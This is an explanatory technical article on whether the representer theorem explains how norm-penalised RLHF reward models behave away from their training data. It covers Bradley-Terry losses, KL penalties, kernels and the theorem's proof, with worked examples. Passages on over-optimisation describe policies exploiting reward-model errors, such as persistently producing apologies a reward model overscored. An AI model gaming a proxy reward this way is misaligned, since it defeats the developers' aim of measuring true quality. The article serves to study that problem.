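# Does the representer theorem explain how penalised reward models behave away from their training data?

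## What is a penalised reward model, and what counts as being away from its data?

A reward model is a learned function that gives a numerical score to a prompt and response. Developers of language models use it in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare a language model's outputs, the reward model learns to predict their choices, and the developers then train the language model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. The learned score is a proxy reward. The true reward is the quality that the score is meant to measure, which nobody can observe directly.

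Training a language model to raise a reward model's score pushes it towards outputs unlike those that people compared. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, warned of "a large distributional shift" between the samples that train a reward model and the samples it later has to score. Two different penalties are supposed to help. One penalises the size of the reward function while the reward model is fitted. The other penalises how far the language model moves while it is optimised. The representer theorem concerns only the first. It shows that, in kernel methods, a model fitted with this kind of penalty is a weighted sum of similarity functions centred on its training data.

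### From comparisons to a score

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT models, describes a three-step pipeline. Labellers wrote demonstrations, and the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on them. Labellers then ranked four to nine responses to each of about 33,000 prompts, and the researchers trained a reward model on every pair within each ranking (a ranking of nine contains 36 pairs). Finally, the researchers optimised the fine-tuned model against the reward model's score. The reward model was a 6-billion-parameter language model with its last layer removed and a single number as its output.

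To get from choices to numbers, the method needs an assumption about how people choose. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability that a person prefers response $y$ to response $y'$ for prompt $x$ depends only on the difference between their rewards:

$$P(y \succ y' \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big), \qquad \sigma(a) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a}}.$$

Equal rewards give a 50% chance, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 3 gives 95%. The model therefore allows for noise, which it needs to do because InstructGPT's training labellers agreed with one another only 72.6% of the time. *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) points out that the model does not allow for cycles, in which people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

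Write $y_i^+$ for the response that won comparison $i$ and $y_i^-$ for the one that lost. Fitting the reward model means choosing $r$ to make the observed choices probable, which is the same as making the Bradley-Terry loss small:

$$L(r) = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \sigma\big(r(x_i,y_i^+) - r(x_i,y_i^-)\big).$$

A pair adds 0.31 to the loss if the model ranks it correctly with a lead of 1, and 1.31 if the model ranks it incorrectly with the same lead.

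This loss depends only on differences between the scores of responses to the same prompt, so adding 100 to every score, or adding any quantity that depends on the prompt alone, changes nothing. The InstructGPT researchers therefore had to choose a zero point, and they set it so that the labellers' demonstrations scored 0 on average. The loss also flattens out when the preferred response already scores much higher than the other. If true rewards run from −5 to 5, a comparison between the best and the worst response has an almost certain outcome, so its label carries very little information about the size of the gap. In *On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits*, Ben Yahmed, Abeille and Calauzènes (2026) measure this effect by the inverse of the slope of $\sigma$ at the largest gap, which exceeds 22,000 in this example. If one response wins every comparison it enters, the loss keeps falling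 as its score rises, so no finite score minimises it.

### Optimising against the score

The policy is the model that produces responses, and $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability it gives to response $y$ for prompt $x$. Reinforcement learning changes the policy's weights to make high-scoring responses more probable. InstructGPT, for example, was trained with proximal policy optimisation (PPO). A frozen copy of the starting model, usually the model after supervised fine-tuning, serves as the reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$.

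Best-of-N sampling draws N responses from a model whose weights stay fixed and keeps the one that the reward model scores highest. This also optimises against the proxy. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an earlier study on summaries of Reddit posts, used both methods. Increasing N widens the search for responses that the reward model scores highly, including those it scores highly by mistake.

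### Two penalties on two different objects

Here are the two penalised problems, the reward model's first:

$$\hat r = \arg\min_{r \in \mathcal H_k} \; L(r) + \lambda \lVert r \rVert_k^2$$

$$\hat\pi = \arg\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb E_{x}\Big[\mathbb E_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[\hat r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

The unknown in the first line is a function from $\mathcal H_k$, the reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS) of a kernel $k$. A kernel measures the similarity of two inputs, here two prompt–response pairs, and equals an inner product of their features. Its RKHS is the space of functions built from it, in which a function's norm bounds its value at any point. For a linear reward $r(x,y) = \theta^\top \phi(x,y)$, with $\phi$ a fixed list of features, the norm penalty can be read as penalising the squared length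 of the weight vector $\theta$. *Bandits with Preference Feedback* (Pásztor, Kassraie and Krause, 2024) fits rewards to comparisons with this objective, apart from a factor of one half on $\lambda$. The penalty also prevents the runaway scores just described, because larger scores now increase the penalty.

The second line optimises over policies while holding $\hat r$ fixed. Raising $\beta$ therefore changes which responses the policy produces without changing any scores. Raising $\lambda$ changes the scores but does not itself constrain the policy. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes KL regularisation as a "last-resort hedge" that limits the damage from a bad proxy without repairing it. It also notes that some recent large-scale training runs have dropped the KL term.

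The InstructGPT objective for the policy has a KL term, but the loss for its reward model has no norm term, and neither does the reward model loss in the summarisation study. Applying the representer theorem to such models therefore requires finding a norm penalty elsewhere, for example in the training process.

The KL in the second line is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another:

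$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}.$$

Suppose a prompt has two possible responses, a plain answer and an answer that opens with an apology, and the reference policy gives the plain answer 90% of the time. A policy that splits evenly between them has a divergence from the reference policy of $0.5\log(0.5/0.9) + 0.5\log(0.5/0.1) \approx 0.51$. A policy that reverses the probabilities, apologising 90% of the time, has a divergence of about 1.76. Suppose also that the reward model mistakenly scores the apology one point higher, and that $\beta = 0.1$. The even split gains 0.4 points of proxy reward over the reference policy and incurs a penalty of 0.05, while the reversed policy gains 0.8 and incurs a penalty of 0.18. The reversed policy therefore has the higher penalised reward, and the penalty does not correct the reward model's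 error.

The average in the KL formula runs over the policy's own responses, so estimating it takes fresh samples from the policy. If the reference policy never apologises, any policy that sometimes does has infinite divergence from it. Best-of-N has no explicit KL term, but its divergence from the model it samples from is at most $\log N - (N-1)/N$. *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (2026) uses this bound to compare sampling with training. For N = 16 the bound is 1.84, slightly more than the divergence from reversing the odds in the example.

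The vocabulary of the field invites a mix-up at this point. Many papers fold the KL term into the reward and write

$$R(x,y) = \hat r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}.$$

Ziegler and colleagues call this the modified reward, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* calls it the full reward, and *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) describes it as the standard construction. "KL-penalised reward" usually means this $R$, not a reward model fitted with a KL penalty. A phrase such as "KL-regularization to the learned reward model", from *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF* (2024), can easily be read in the second sense, although the rest of that sentence places the penalty in the policy step. $R$ changes whenever the policy changes, so it is not a fixed function of the response. It gives a bonus to a response that the policy has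 made rarer than it was under the reference policy. The representer theorem is about $\hat r$, and it does not carry over to $R$ just because both have a penalty.

### Three senses of "off-data"

Whether a response is away from the training data depends on $\mu(y \mid x)$, the distribution from which the compared responses came, which need not be the reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Most of InstructGPT's comparisons were between outputs of supervised models, but some came from models already trained with PPO. Song and colleagues note that some theoretical work assumes $\mu = \pi_{\text{ref}}$ and other work does not. The prompts used for labelling can also differ from those used for training the policy, and *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) gives them separate symbols. Staying near the reference policy is the same as staying near the data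 only if $\mu = \pi_{\text{ref}}$ and the two prompt distributions match.

A response can be off-data because it has zero probability under $\mu$. The usual measure of coverage in probability, the ratio $\pi(y \mid x)/\mu(y \mid x)$, is then infinite whenever the policy can produce the response. This case is rarer than it sounds for language models, because a standard one gives every possible next token positive probability. Exact zeros arise mainly when developers cut off unlikely tokens during sampling.

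Low probability is the more common case. If a kind of response turns up once in a million draws, a set of 200,000 sampled responses has about an 82% chance of containing none. A policy that produces such responses 1% of the time has multiplied their frequency by 10,000. Theorems that require only a finite ratio still apply, but labellers may never have judged such a response.

The last sense concerns features rather than frequency, and for comparisons the relevant features are differences. With a linear reward, comparison $i$ depends on $\theta$ only through $\theta^\top z_i$, where $z_i = \phi(x_i,y_i^+) - \phi(x_i,y_i^-)$. *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF* (2024) calls $z_i$ the differential feature of the pair. If a direction in feature space is orthogonal to every $z_i$, changing $\theta$ along it changes no predicted choice, so the comparisons cannot determine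 the weight in that direction, however many there are.

*Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) gives an example with one prompt and two responses, whose features are (1, 1) and (1, 0). Both responses appear in every comparison, but their features differ by (0, 1), so the weight on the first feature never enters. The gap between the two scores is therefore well measured, even though neither score is determined on its own.

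A response can be away from the data in either sense without being away from it in the other. Suppose we describe each response by two features, whether it carries a disclaimer (1 or 0) and how many worked steps it contains. Half of the sampled responses carry a disclaimer, but labellers only compare two responses with a disclaimer or two without, because of how the labelling tool pairs them. The fitted model puts a weight of 0.5 on each worked step.

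- A response with a disclaimer and four worked steps turns up once in a million draws, and no labeller has seen one. Its lead over a two-step response with a disclaimer is nevertheless 2 × 0.5 = 1, and the comparisons fix that number, provided that the reward really is linear. The response is rare, but its features are familiar.
- Two-step responses are common both with and without the disclaimer. The gap between them is the weight on the disclaimer, which cancels out of every comparison. A weight of −10 fits the labels exactly as well as +10. A norm penalty would choose 0, but that value comes from the penalty and not from anything a labeller did.

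In this example, the features of the labelled responses span the whole plane, but their differences span only a line. With a kernel, the span of the data is the set of all weighted sums of the kernel functions centred on the training inputs, and comparisons determine the reward only along differences of those functions. Many common kernels have infinite-dimensional feature spaces, where nearly every new response has some part of its features outside the span, so it is more useful to ask how large that part is. This all assumes that the features are fixed. In the InstructGPT reward model they could change during training, as Zhu and colleagues acknowledge when they freeze them for their analysis.

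More comparisons from the same source do not always help. Zhu and colleagues construct a problem with four responses in which the policy that picks the response with the highest fitted score falls short of the best response by at least 0.1 on average, for every number of comparisons above one.

### Over-optimisation

Over-optimisation occurs when proxy reward keeps rising while true reward falls. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert distinguishes it from overfitting, in which a model keeps improving on its training distribution but fails to generalise beyond it.

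*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) uses essentially the same definition, but replaces the KL penalty with a fixed limit on the policy's divergence. Experimenters need a stand-in for the true reward to observe its fall. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) uses a second, "gold" reward model, while the summarisation study used human labellers, whose preferences eventually ran opposite to the score.

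It is not clear that every such failure happens away from the data. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had learned during its own training to give high scores to responses containing apologies. The policy then produced apologies persistently, and the training run collapsed. Apologies are common, and labellers may well have seen many of them. The error could have been an accidental correlation well within the training data that mattered only once the policy was optimised. Someone relying on a theory of what a reward model does away from its data would miss that kind of error or catch it late.

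So the representer theorem covers less than its statement suggests. It describes $\hat r$, given a kernel and a norm penalty, but problems arise when a policy is optimised for high values of $\hat r$ under a different penalty, or under none. The questions are how far the theorem can explain where a learned reward can be trusted, in each of the three senses of off-data, and how much of the remaining risk the KL penalty removes.

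## What does the representer theorem prove?

Fitting a function with a norm penalty can mean searching a space with infinitely many dimensions. The representer theorem reduces this optimisation problem to finding one number per training input. This also restricts what the fitted function can look like at unlabelled inputs, which is why the theorem matters for reward models.

### Kernels and the functions built from them

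Write $x$ for a whole input, which for a reward model is a prompt together with a response. A kernel is a symmetric function $k(x,x')$ that satisfies

$$\sum_{i}\sum_{j} c_i c_j\, k(x_i,x_j) \ge 0$$

for every finite list of inputs $x_i$ and real numbers $c_i$. This condition is what allows us to treat $k$ as an inner product of features. The inputs themselves need no geometry. Kanagawa, Hennig and colleagues (2025), in *Gaussian Processes and Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces*, list kernels on graphs and molecules, and also string kernels, which compare pieces of text by the substrings they share.

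A common kernel for numbers or vectors is the squared-exponential kernel, $k(x,x') = \exp(-\lVert x-x'\rVert^2/\gamma^2)$, where the bandwidth $\gamma$ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. Suppose we crudely describe a response only by its length in hundreds of words, and set $\gamma = 1$. A 100-word response then has similarity 1 to itself, 0.37 to a 200-word response and 0.02 to a 300-word response.

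The feature map sends an input $x$ to the function $k(\cdot,x)$, which gives the similarity of $x$ to every possible input. Weighted sums of these functions, such as $f = \sum_i a_i k(\cdot,z_i)$ and $h = \sum_j b_j k(\cdot,z'_j)$, have the inner product

$$\langle f,h\rangle_k = \sum_i\sum_j a_i b_j\, k(z_i,z'_j),$$

and the norm of $f$ is $\lVert f\rVert_k = \sqrt{\langle f,f\rangle_k}$. The RKHS $\mathcal H_k$ contains all such finite sums and the limits of sequences of them that converge in this norm. By the Moore–Aronszajn theorem each kernel has exactly one RKHS, so anyone who chooses a kernel has also chosen a space of functions and a way of measuring their size.

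Taking $h = k(\cdot,x)$ in the inner product gives $\sum_i a_i k(z_i,x)$, which is just $f(x)$. This is the reproducing property:

$$f(x) = \langle f, k(\cdot,x)\rangle_k .$$

To evaluate a function at a point, in other words, we take its inner product with the kernel function centred there. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then bounds the value:

$$|f(x)| \le \lVert f\rVert_k \sqrt{k(x,x)} .$$

In the example with response lengths, let $f = 2k(\cdot,1) - k(\cdot,2)$. Its value is 1.63 at 100 words and −0.26 at 200 words. Its squared norm is $4 + 1 - 4(0.37) \approx 3.53$, so its norm is about 1.88. Since $k(x,x) = 1$ for this kernel, the function's absolute value cannot exceed this norm at any response length. The same inequality applied to a difference $f - h$ shows that two functions close together in norm are close at every input where $k(x,x)$ is moderate. A norm penalty therefore limits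 the size of the function's values everywhere, including at inputs with no labels, but it does not ensure that those values are correct.

### The theorem

Kimeldorf and Wahba proved the original version in *Some results on Tchebycheffian spline functions and stochastic processes* (1971). It covered the penalty $\lambda\lVert f\rVert_k^2$ combined with either squared error or exact constraints on the function's values. In *A Generalized Representer Theorem* (2001), Schölkopf, Herbrich and Smola proved the same conclusion under much weaker assumptions.

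In their version there are $m$ training inputs $x_1,\dots,x_m$ with labels $t_1,\dots,t_m$. The loss $c$ can be any function of the inputs, the labels and the values $f(x_1),\dots,f(x_m)$. The penalty is $g(\lVert f\rVert_k)$, where $g$ is strictly increasing. Then every function in $\mathcal H_k$ that minimises

$$c\big(f(x_1),\dots,f(x_m)\big) + g\big(\lVert f\rVert_k\big)$$

has the form

$$f(\cdot) = \sum_{i=1}^m \alpha_i\, k(\cdot,x_i)$$

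for some real numbers $\alpha_i$. (The inputs and labels are fixed, so the formula leaves them out.)

The one real restriction on the loss $c$ is that it can depend on $f$ only through its values at the training inputs. The loss need not be convex, smooth, or a sum with one term per example, and it can take the value $+\infty$, which lets it encode exact constraints. The comparison loss for reward models meets the restriction, and Ben Yahmed and colleagues use the theorem in this way to make their infinite-dimensional problem tractable.

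Dinuzzo and Schölkopf, in *The representer theorem for Hilbert spaces*, generalise further by replacing the values $f(x_i)$ with other measurements, which can be any bounded linear functionals of $f$, such as its average over a probability distribution or the difference between two of its values. Each measurement then contributes its own function to the sum. Morteza (2023), in *Representer Theorems for Metric and Preference Learning*, proves a related result for learning preferences and a measure of distance at the same time.

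In practice the theorem turns an impossible search into an ordinary one. Let $K$ be the matrix with entries $k(x_i,x_j)$. The values of $f$ at the training inputs are then the entries of $K\alpha$, and the squared norm is $\alpha^\top K\alpha$, so a computer only has to find the $m$ numbers in $\alpha$. With mean squared error and the penalty $\lambda\lVert f\rVert_k^2$ (kernel ridge regression) there is even a formula:

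$$\alpha = (K + m\lambda I)^{-1} t .$$

For instance, with a single label $t_1$ at 100 words, the fitted function is $\frac{t_1}{1+\lambda}\,k(\cdot,1)$. A larger $\lambda$ shrinks the curve without changing its shape.

The fitted function is unique in kernel ridge regression, but the coefficients may not be. If two training inputs have identical features, we can move weight from one to the other without changing the function. So we shouldn't read $\alpha_i$ as the influence of example $i$ without checking that $K$ is invertible.

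Schölkopf and colleagues presented the theorem mainly as a computational benefit, writing that it lets one "recklessly carry out algorithms in infinite dimensional spaces". For judging where a learned reward can be trusted, however, the proof is more informative than the formula.

### The proof, step by step

Let $S$ be the span of the data, that is, of $k(\cdot,x_1),\dots,k(\cdot,x_m)$. It has at most $m$ dimensions, so every $f$ in $\mathcal H_k$ has an orthogonal projection onto it. Split $f$ accordingly:

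$$f = f_S + v, \qquad f_S \in S, \qquad \langle v, k(\cdot,x_i)\rangle_k = 0 \ \text{ for every } i .$$

The function $v$ is the unseen component of $f$. By the reproducing property,

$$v(x_i) = \langle v, k(\cdot,x_i)\rangle_k = 0,$$

so $v$ vanishes at every training input, and $f$ and $f_S$ agree at all of them. Since the loss depends only on those values, it is the same for $f$ as for $f_S$.

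The penalty is not the same. Because $f_S$ and $v$ are orthogonal, Pythagoras' theorem gives

$$\lVert f\rVert_k^2 = \lVert f_S\rVert_k^2 + \lVert v\rVert_k^2 .$$

Unless $v$ is zero, $f$ has a larger norm than $f_S$ and, because $g$ is strictly increasing, a larger penalty. Any function with an unseen component therefore has a higher objective value than its projection $f_S$, so it cannot be a minimiser.

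The earlier example of response lengths, with one labelled response of 100 words, illustrates how large an unseen component can be. The function $f = k(\cdot,2)$ peaks at 200 words.

| | Value at 100 words (labelled) | Value at 200 words (unlabelled) | Squared norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| $f$ | 0.37 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| $f_S = 0.37\,k(\cdot,1)$ | 0.37 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| $v = f - f_S$ | 0 | 0.86 | 0.86 |

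No label at 100 words, however accurate, can distinguish $f$ from $f_S$. They differ by 0.86 at 200 words, and the choice between them depends only on the penalty. With the unseen component removed, the function's values away from the data come from the kernel functions centred on the data, and they need not be zero. At 200 words, $f_S$ is 0.14.

The proof assumes that a minimiser exists, an assumption Argyriou and Dinuzzo (2014) also make explicitly in *A Unifying View of Representer Theorems*. For the cases that matter here, existence is easy to prove. Suppose the loss is continuous and bounded below, as the Bradley-Terry loss is, and the penalty is $\lambda\lVert f\rVert_k^2$ with $\lambda > 0$. Projecting a function onto $S$ never increases the objective, so we need only search $S$. Since $S$ is finite-dimensional and the objective grows without limit as the norm does, the objective attains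 its minimum. Without the penalty this argument fails, and the runaway scores described earlier become possible again.

### Which penalties qualify

The proof used one property of the penalty: adding an orthogonal component raises it. In *When is there a representer theorem?*, Argyriou, Micchelli and Pontil (2009) asked which penalties $\Omega(f)$ have a representer theorem, meaning that at least one minimiser lies in the span for every data set. Among differentiable penalties in a space of two or more dimensions, these are exactly the nondecreasing functions of the norm.

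These penalties are sufficient, and we can show that they are also necessary by using a data set with one measurement. For any $w$ in the space, we minimise $\Omega(z)$ subject to $\langle z,w\rangle = \langle w,w\rangle$. The only multiple of $w$ that meets this constraint is $w$ itself, so if a representer theorem holds, $w$ must be a minimiser. But $w + p$ also meets the constraint whenever $p$ is orthogonal to $w$, so $\Omega(w+p) \ge \Omega(w)$ for all such $p$. If $\Omega$ is differentiable, its slope at $w$ must then be zero in every direction orthogonal to $w$. Movement along a sphere centred on the origin is always orthogonal to the radius, so $\Omega$ is constant on each sphere and depends only on the norm.

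Later work removed the assumption of differentiability. Dinuzzo and Schölkopf needed only lower semicontinuity, which roughly means that the penalty never jumps upwards in the limit. Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2013), in *Characterizing the Representer Theorem*, needed no continuity at all. Their condition is that a function with a larger norm never has a smaller penalty. This allows functions of equal norm to have different penalties, but only on at most countably many spheres. A more useful consequence is that a penalty that is itself a norm must be a multiple of the Hilbert space norm.

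That rules out some popular penalties. Suppose a linear reward model has two features and must exactly fit one labelled response, with features (2, 1) and score 2. Minimising the squared length of the weight vector gives weights (0.8, 0.4), a multiple of (2, 1), as the theorem requires. Minimising the sum of the absolute weights, which statisticians do to make many weights exactly zero, gives (1, 0). These weights are not a multiple of (2, 1), so they lie outside the span of the data. A new response with features (0, 1) scores 0.4 under the squared-length penalty and 0 under the other.

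A penalty can also fail the theorem's condition under one kernel and meet it under another. The weighted penalty $w_1^2 + 4w_2^2$ is not a function of the ordinary length of $w$, but it is the squared norm for a different kernel, $k(x,x') = x_1x'_1 + \tfrac14 x_2x'_2$, so the theorem applies with that kernel. The fitted weights are now about (0.94, 0.12), and the new response scores 0.12. Choosing a quadratic penalty is therefore the same as choosing a kernel, and the choice affects the unlabelled response's score even when the labelled response's score stays fixed.

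The theorem's conclusion that every minimiser lies in the span depends on $g$ being strictly increasing. If $g$ is nondecreasing but flat in places, removing the unseen component can leave the objective unchanged. Schölkopf and colleagues point out that whenever a minimiser exists, there is still one in the span. However, there may be others outside it.

A hard limit on the norm, such as $\lVert f\rVert_k \le 1$, behaves this way because it is equivalent to a penalty of zero inside the limit and infinity outside. Suppose the label at 100 words is 0.37. Then $k(\cdot,2)$ and $0.37\,k(\cdot,1)$ both satisfy the limit and fit the label exactly, so both are minimisers, but at 200 words the first gives 1.00 and the second gives 0.14. The weak form of the theorem holds here, but it gives us almost no information about which value an optimiser will return at 200 words. With no penalty at all, the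 problem is worse, because we can add any multiple of $v$ without changing the objective. For predictions away from the data, we need *every* minimiser to lie in the span, which requires a penalty that strictly increases with the norm.

### Functions that escape the penalty

Two extensions of the theorem, both in the paper by Schölkopf and colleagues, change the fit's behaviour away from the data.

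In the semiparametric version the model is a sum $f + h$, where $f$ comes from $\mathcal H_k$ and $h$ is a weighted sum of a few chosen functions $\psi_1,\dots,\psi_M$. The penalty applies only to $f$. Any minimiser then has the form

$$\sum_{i=1}^m \alpha_i\, k(\cdot,x_i) + \sum_{p=1}^M \beta_p\, \psi_p(\cdot),$$

with the coefficients $\beta_p$ free to take any size. The usual example is the constant offset in a support vector machine, which shifts all the outputs by the same amount at no cost. Schölkopf and colleagues state the result without proof, but the reason is simple. Hold $h$ at its best value, and what remains is an ordinary penalised problem in $f$, to which the original theorem applies.

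The one extra condition is that no nonzero combination of the $\psi_p$ is zero at every training input. If one were, we could add any multiple of it to the fitted function without changing the loss or the penalty, so the data would not determine its coefficient. When the training data are comparisons, the condition is instead that no nonzero combination takes equal values on the compared responses in every comparison. A constant offset fails this condition because it cancels from every comparison.

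The unpenalised functions can dominate the prediction far from the data. Suppose people have scored three responses of 100, 200 and 300 words at 1, 2 and 3, and we add length, measured in hundreds of words, as an unpenalised function, $\psi_1(x) = x$. The best fit sets $f = 0$ and $\beta_1 = 1$, which matches every label with no penalty, and it gives a 2,000-word response a score of 20. Without $\psi_1$, the squared-exponential kernel alone gives the same response a score of almost 0. We cannot tell from the three labels which score is closer to the truth. If people prefer longer answers up to about 300 words but dislike them beyond that, a policy optimised against the semiparametric model will learn to write answers that are too long.

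Biased regularisation keeps the penalty on the whole function but moves its centre. Instead of $\lVert f\rVert_k^2$, we penalise $\lVert f - f_0\rVert_k^2$, the squared distance from a function $f_0$ chosen in advance. Writing $f = f_0 + u$ turns this back into the original problem. The loss depends on $u$ only through its values at the training inputs, because $f_0$ is fixed, and the penalty is $\lVert u\rVert_k^2$. The theorem puts $u$ in the span of the data, so

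$$\hat f(\cdot) = f_0(\cdot) + \sum_{i=1}^m \alpha_i\, k(\cdot,x_i) .$$

If $f_0$ belongs to $\mathcal H_k$, the fit has the same unseen component as $f_0$. The labels affect only the component in the span. The ordinary norm penalty is the special case $f_0 = 0$.

The same formula appears in regression with Gaussian processes, which are probability distributions over functions. Kanagawa and colleagues show that if the prior has mean $m_0(x)$ and covariance $k$, the posterior mean is $m_0(x)$ plus a weighted sum of kernel functions centred on the training inputs. The weights depend on how far the labels depart from $m_0$. With $m_0 = 0$ and Gaussian noise of variance $\sigma^2$, the posterior mean equals the kernel ridge regression estimate with $\lambda = \sigma^2/m$. On this reading, $f_0$ is the prior mean, which represents what the modeller believed before seeing any labels.

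Take one label of 0.5 at 100 words and fit it exactly, first with $f_0 = 0$ and then with the more pessimistic $f_0 = -1$:

| Length | Fit with $f_0 = 0$ | Fit with $f_0 = -1$ |
|---|---|---|
| 100 words (labelled) | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 200 words | 0.18 | −0.45 |
| 400 words | 0.00 | −1.00 |

At 400 words the two models differ by a full point, and all of that difference was there before anyone collected a label.

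A low constant $f_0$ can make a reward model cautious about unfamiliar responses only if the labels have a fixed zero, which comparisons lack. When the model is trained on comparisons, changing $f_0$ from 0 to $-1$ leaves the fitted $u$ unchanged and lowers every score by one, so the ranking of responses and the highest-scoring policy stay the same. To make such a model pessimistic about unfamiliar responses, someone has to set $f_0$ lower for them than for familiar ones, which requires deciding in advance which responses are unfamiliar.

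### Form without accuracy

The representer theorem holds whether or not the labels are correct. If we swap the winner and loser in every comparison, the fitted reward is still a weighted sum of kernel functions centred on the same inputs. The theorem also holds when the kernel is a poor choice. For example, the function that equals 1 when $x = x'$ and 0 otherwise is a valid kernel, and Kanagawa and colleagues use a multiple of it to represent noise. A model fitted with this kernel still has the form given by the theorem, but it is exactly zero everywhere except at the training inputs, so it cannot distinguish one new response from another.

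With a better kernel the fit does generalise, but the split from the proof shows what it can still miss. Suppose the true reward $f^*$ belongs to $\mathcal H_k$, which is already an assumption. It has its own projection $f^*_S$ onto the span of the data and its own unseen component $v^*$. The error of the fitted function $\hat f$ at any input is then

$$f^*(x) - \hat f(x) = \big(f^*_S(x) - \hat f(x)\big) + v^*(x) .$$

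More labels at the same inputs, or more careful ones, can shrink the term in brackets but cannot affect $v^*(x)$, because $v^*$ is zero at every labelled input. The proof removes the unseen component from the estimate because it increases the penalty without improving the fit, which is not evidence that the true reward lacks such a component.

The earlier table shows how large the error can be. Suppose the true reward is $k(\cdot,2)$ and a thousand labellers agree that the 100-word response is worth 0.37. With a negligible penalty, the fitted reward is $0.37\,k(\cdot,1)$, which is correct at 100 words but gives 0.14 at 200 words, where the true reward is 1. A label at 200 words would remove the error completely, since the span would then include $k(\cdot,2)$. Without that label, bounding the error requires an assumption about the size of the true reward's norm, which the representer theorem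 does not supply.

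## What does a norm-penalised reward model predict away from its data?

The examples so far used scores as labels, but a reward model learns from comparisons. A comparison measures the difference between two values of the reward, which Dinuzzo and Schölkopf's version of the theorem allows. So the theorem still applies, but the fitted reward is now a sum of different functions than before.

### The theorem for comparisons

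Let $w_i$ be the winner of comparison $i$ and $l_i$ the loser, each a prompt together with a response. By the reproducing property,

$$r(w_i) - r(l_i) = \langle r, d_i\rangle_k, \qquad d_i = k(\cdot,w_i) - k(\cdot,l_i).$$

The loss depends on $r$ only through these inner products, so the proof in the previous section carries over with $d_i$ in place of $k(\cdot,x_i)$, and

$$\hat r(\cdot) = \sum_{i=1}^n \theta_i\,\big[k(\cdot,w_i) - k(\cdot,l_i)\big].$$

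Ben Yahmed and colleagues write their fitted reward in this form. The inner product of $d_i$ and $d_j$ is what Pásztor and colleagues call the dueling kernel:

$$k_D\big((w_i,l_i),(w_j,l_j)\big) = k(w_i,w_j) + k(l_i,l_j) - k(w_i,l_j) - k(l_i,w_j).$$

The kernel $k_D$ measures the similarity of two comparisons, and it turns preference learning into ordinary logistic regression with pairs as inputs. *Bayesian Optimization from Human Feedback* (Kayal, Vakili and colleagues, 2025) uses the same kernel. *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning* (Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues, 2011) had already derived it from a Gaussian process. If the reward has prior covariance $k$, $k_D$ is the covariance between two differences in reward. *Learning Kernel-Based MDPs from Episodic Preferential Feedback* (2026) extends the construction to comparisons between whole sequences of actions.

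The coefficients also have a simple meaning. Pásztor and colleagues minimise the Bradley-Terry loss plus $\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert r\rVert_k^2$, and the rest of this section keeps their factor of one half. Setting the derivative with respect to $r$ to zero gives

$$\lambda\theta_i = \sigma(-m_i), \qquad m_i = \hat r(w_i) - \hat r(l_i).$$

The right-hand side is the probability that the fitted model gives to the choice the labeller did not make. A comparison therefore gets more weight when the fitted model gives the labeller's actual choice a lower probability. Every weight $\theta_i$ lies between 0 and $1/\lambda$.

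(Anyone implementing this from the papers should check the penalty. All three recent papers print it as the sum of squared coefficients, $\lVert\theta\rVert^2$, when they rewrite the problem in terms of $\theta$. The squared RKHS norm is $\theta^\top K\theta$, where $K$ is the matrix of dueling-kernel values, and the two generally give different fits.)

Comparisons cannot determine a constant added to every reward, and the formula does not supply one, because a constant added to the kernel appears in both $k(\cdot,w_i)$ and $k(\cdot,l_i)$ and cancels. Pásztor and colleagues remove the ambiguity by assuming that the functions used to build the kernel average to zero.

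The formula also shows that a new response's score depends only on its similarity to past winners and losers. If the response is equally similar to a comparison's winner and loser, that comparison contributes nothing to its score, however good the response is.

How similarity works across prompts matters here too. Write an input as $(p,y)$, a prompt and a response, and suppose we multiply a kernel on prompts by a kernel on responses. Then

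$$\hat r(p,y) = \sum_i \theta_i\, k_P(p,p_i)\,\big[k_R(y,y_i^+) - k_R(y,y_i^-)\big],$$

so each comparison counts in proportion to the similarity of its prompt. For a prompt unlike any in the data, all the responses score close to zero and the model has almost no preference between them. Suppose we add the two kernels instead. The prompt is the same on both sides of a comparison, so $k_P$ cancels, and the model ranks responses identically for every prompt. A joke that won in answer to a request for jokes would then also score well as an answer to a medical question.

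### One comparison, worked in full

Suppose we describe each response by a single number $x$, the warmth of its tone. Zero is neutral, negative values are cold, and 10 is gushing flattery. A labeller has made one comparison, preferring a slightly warm response ($x=1$) to a neutral one ($x=0$). We set $\lambda = 0.1$.

With one comparison there is one coefficient, and the margin is $m = \theta K$, where $K$ is the dueling kernel of the pair with itself. The condition becomes

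$$0.1\,\theta = \sigma(-\theta K).$$

For the linear kernel $k(x,x') = xx'$, $K = 1 + 0 - 0 - 0 = 1$. The left side of the equation rises with $\theta$ and the right side falls, so the only solution is $\theta \approx 1.63$. The fitted reward is $\hat r(x) = \theta(x\cdot 1 - x\cdot 0) = 1.63x$.

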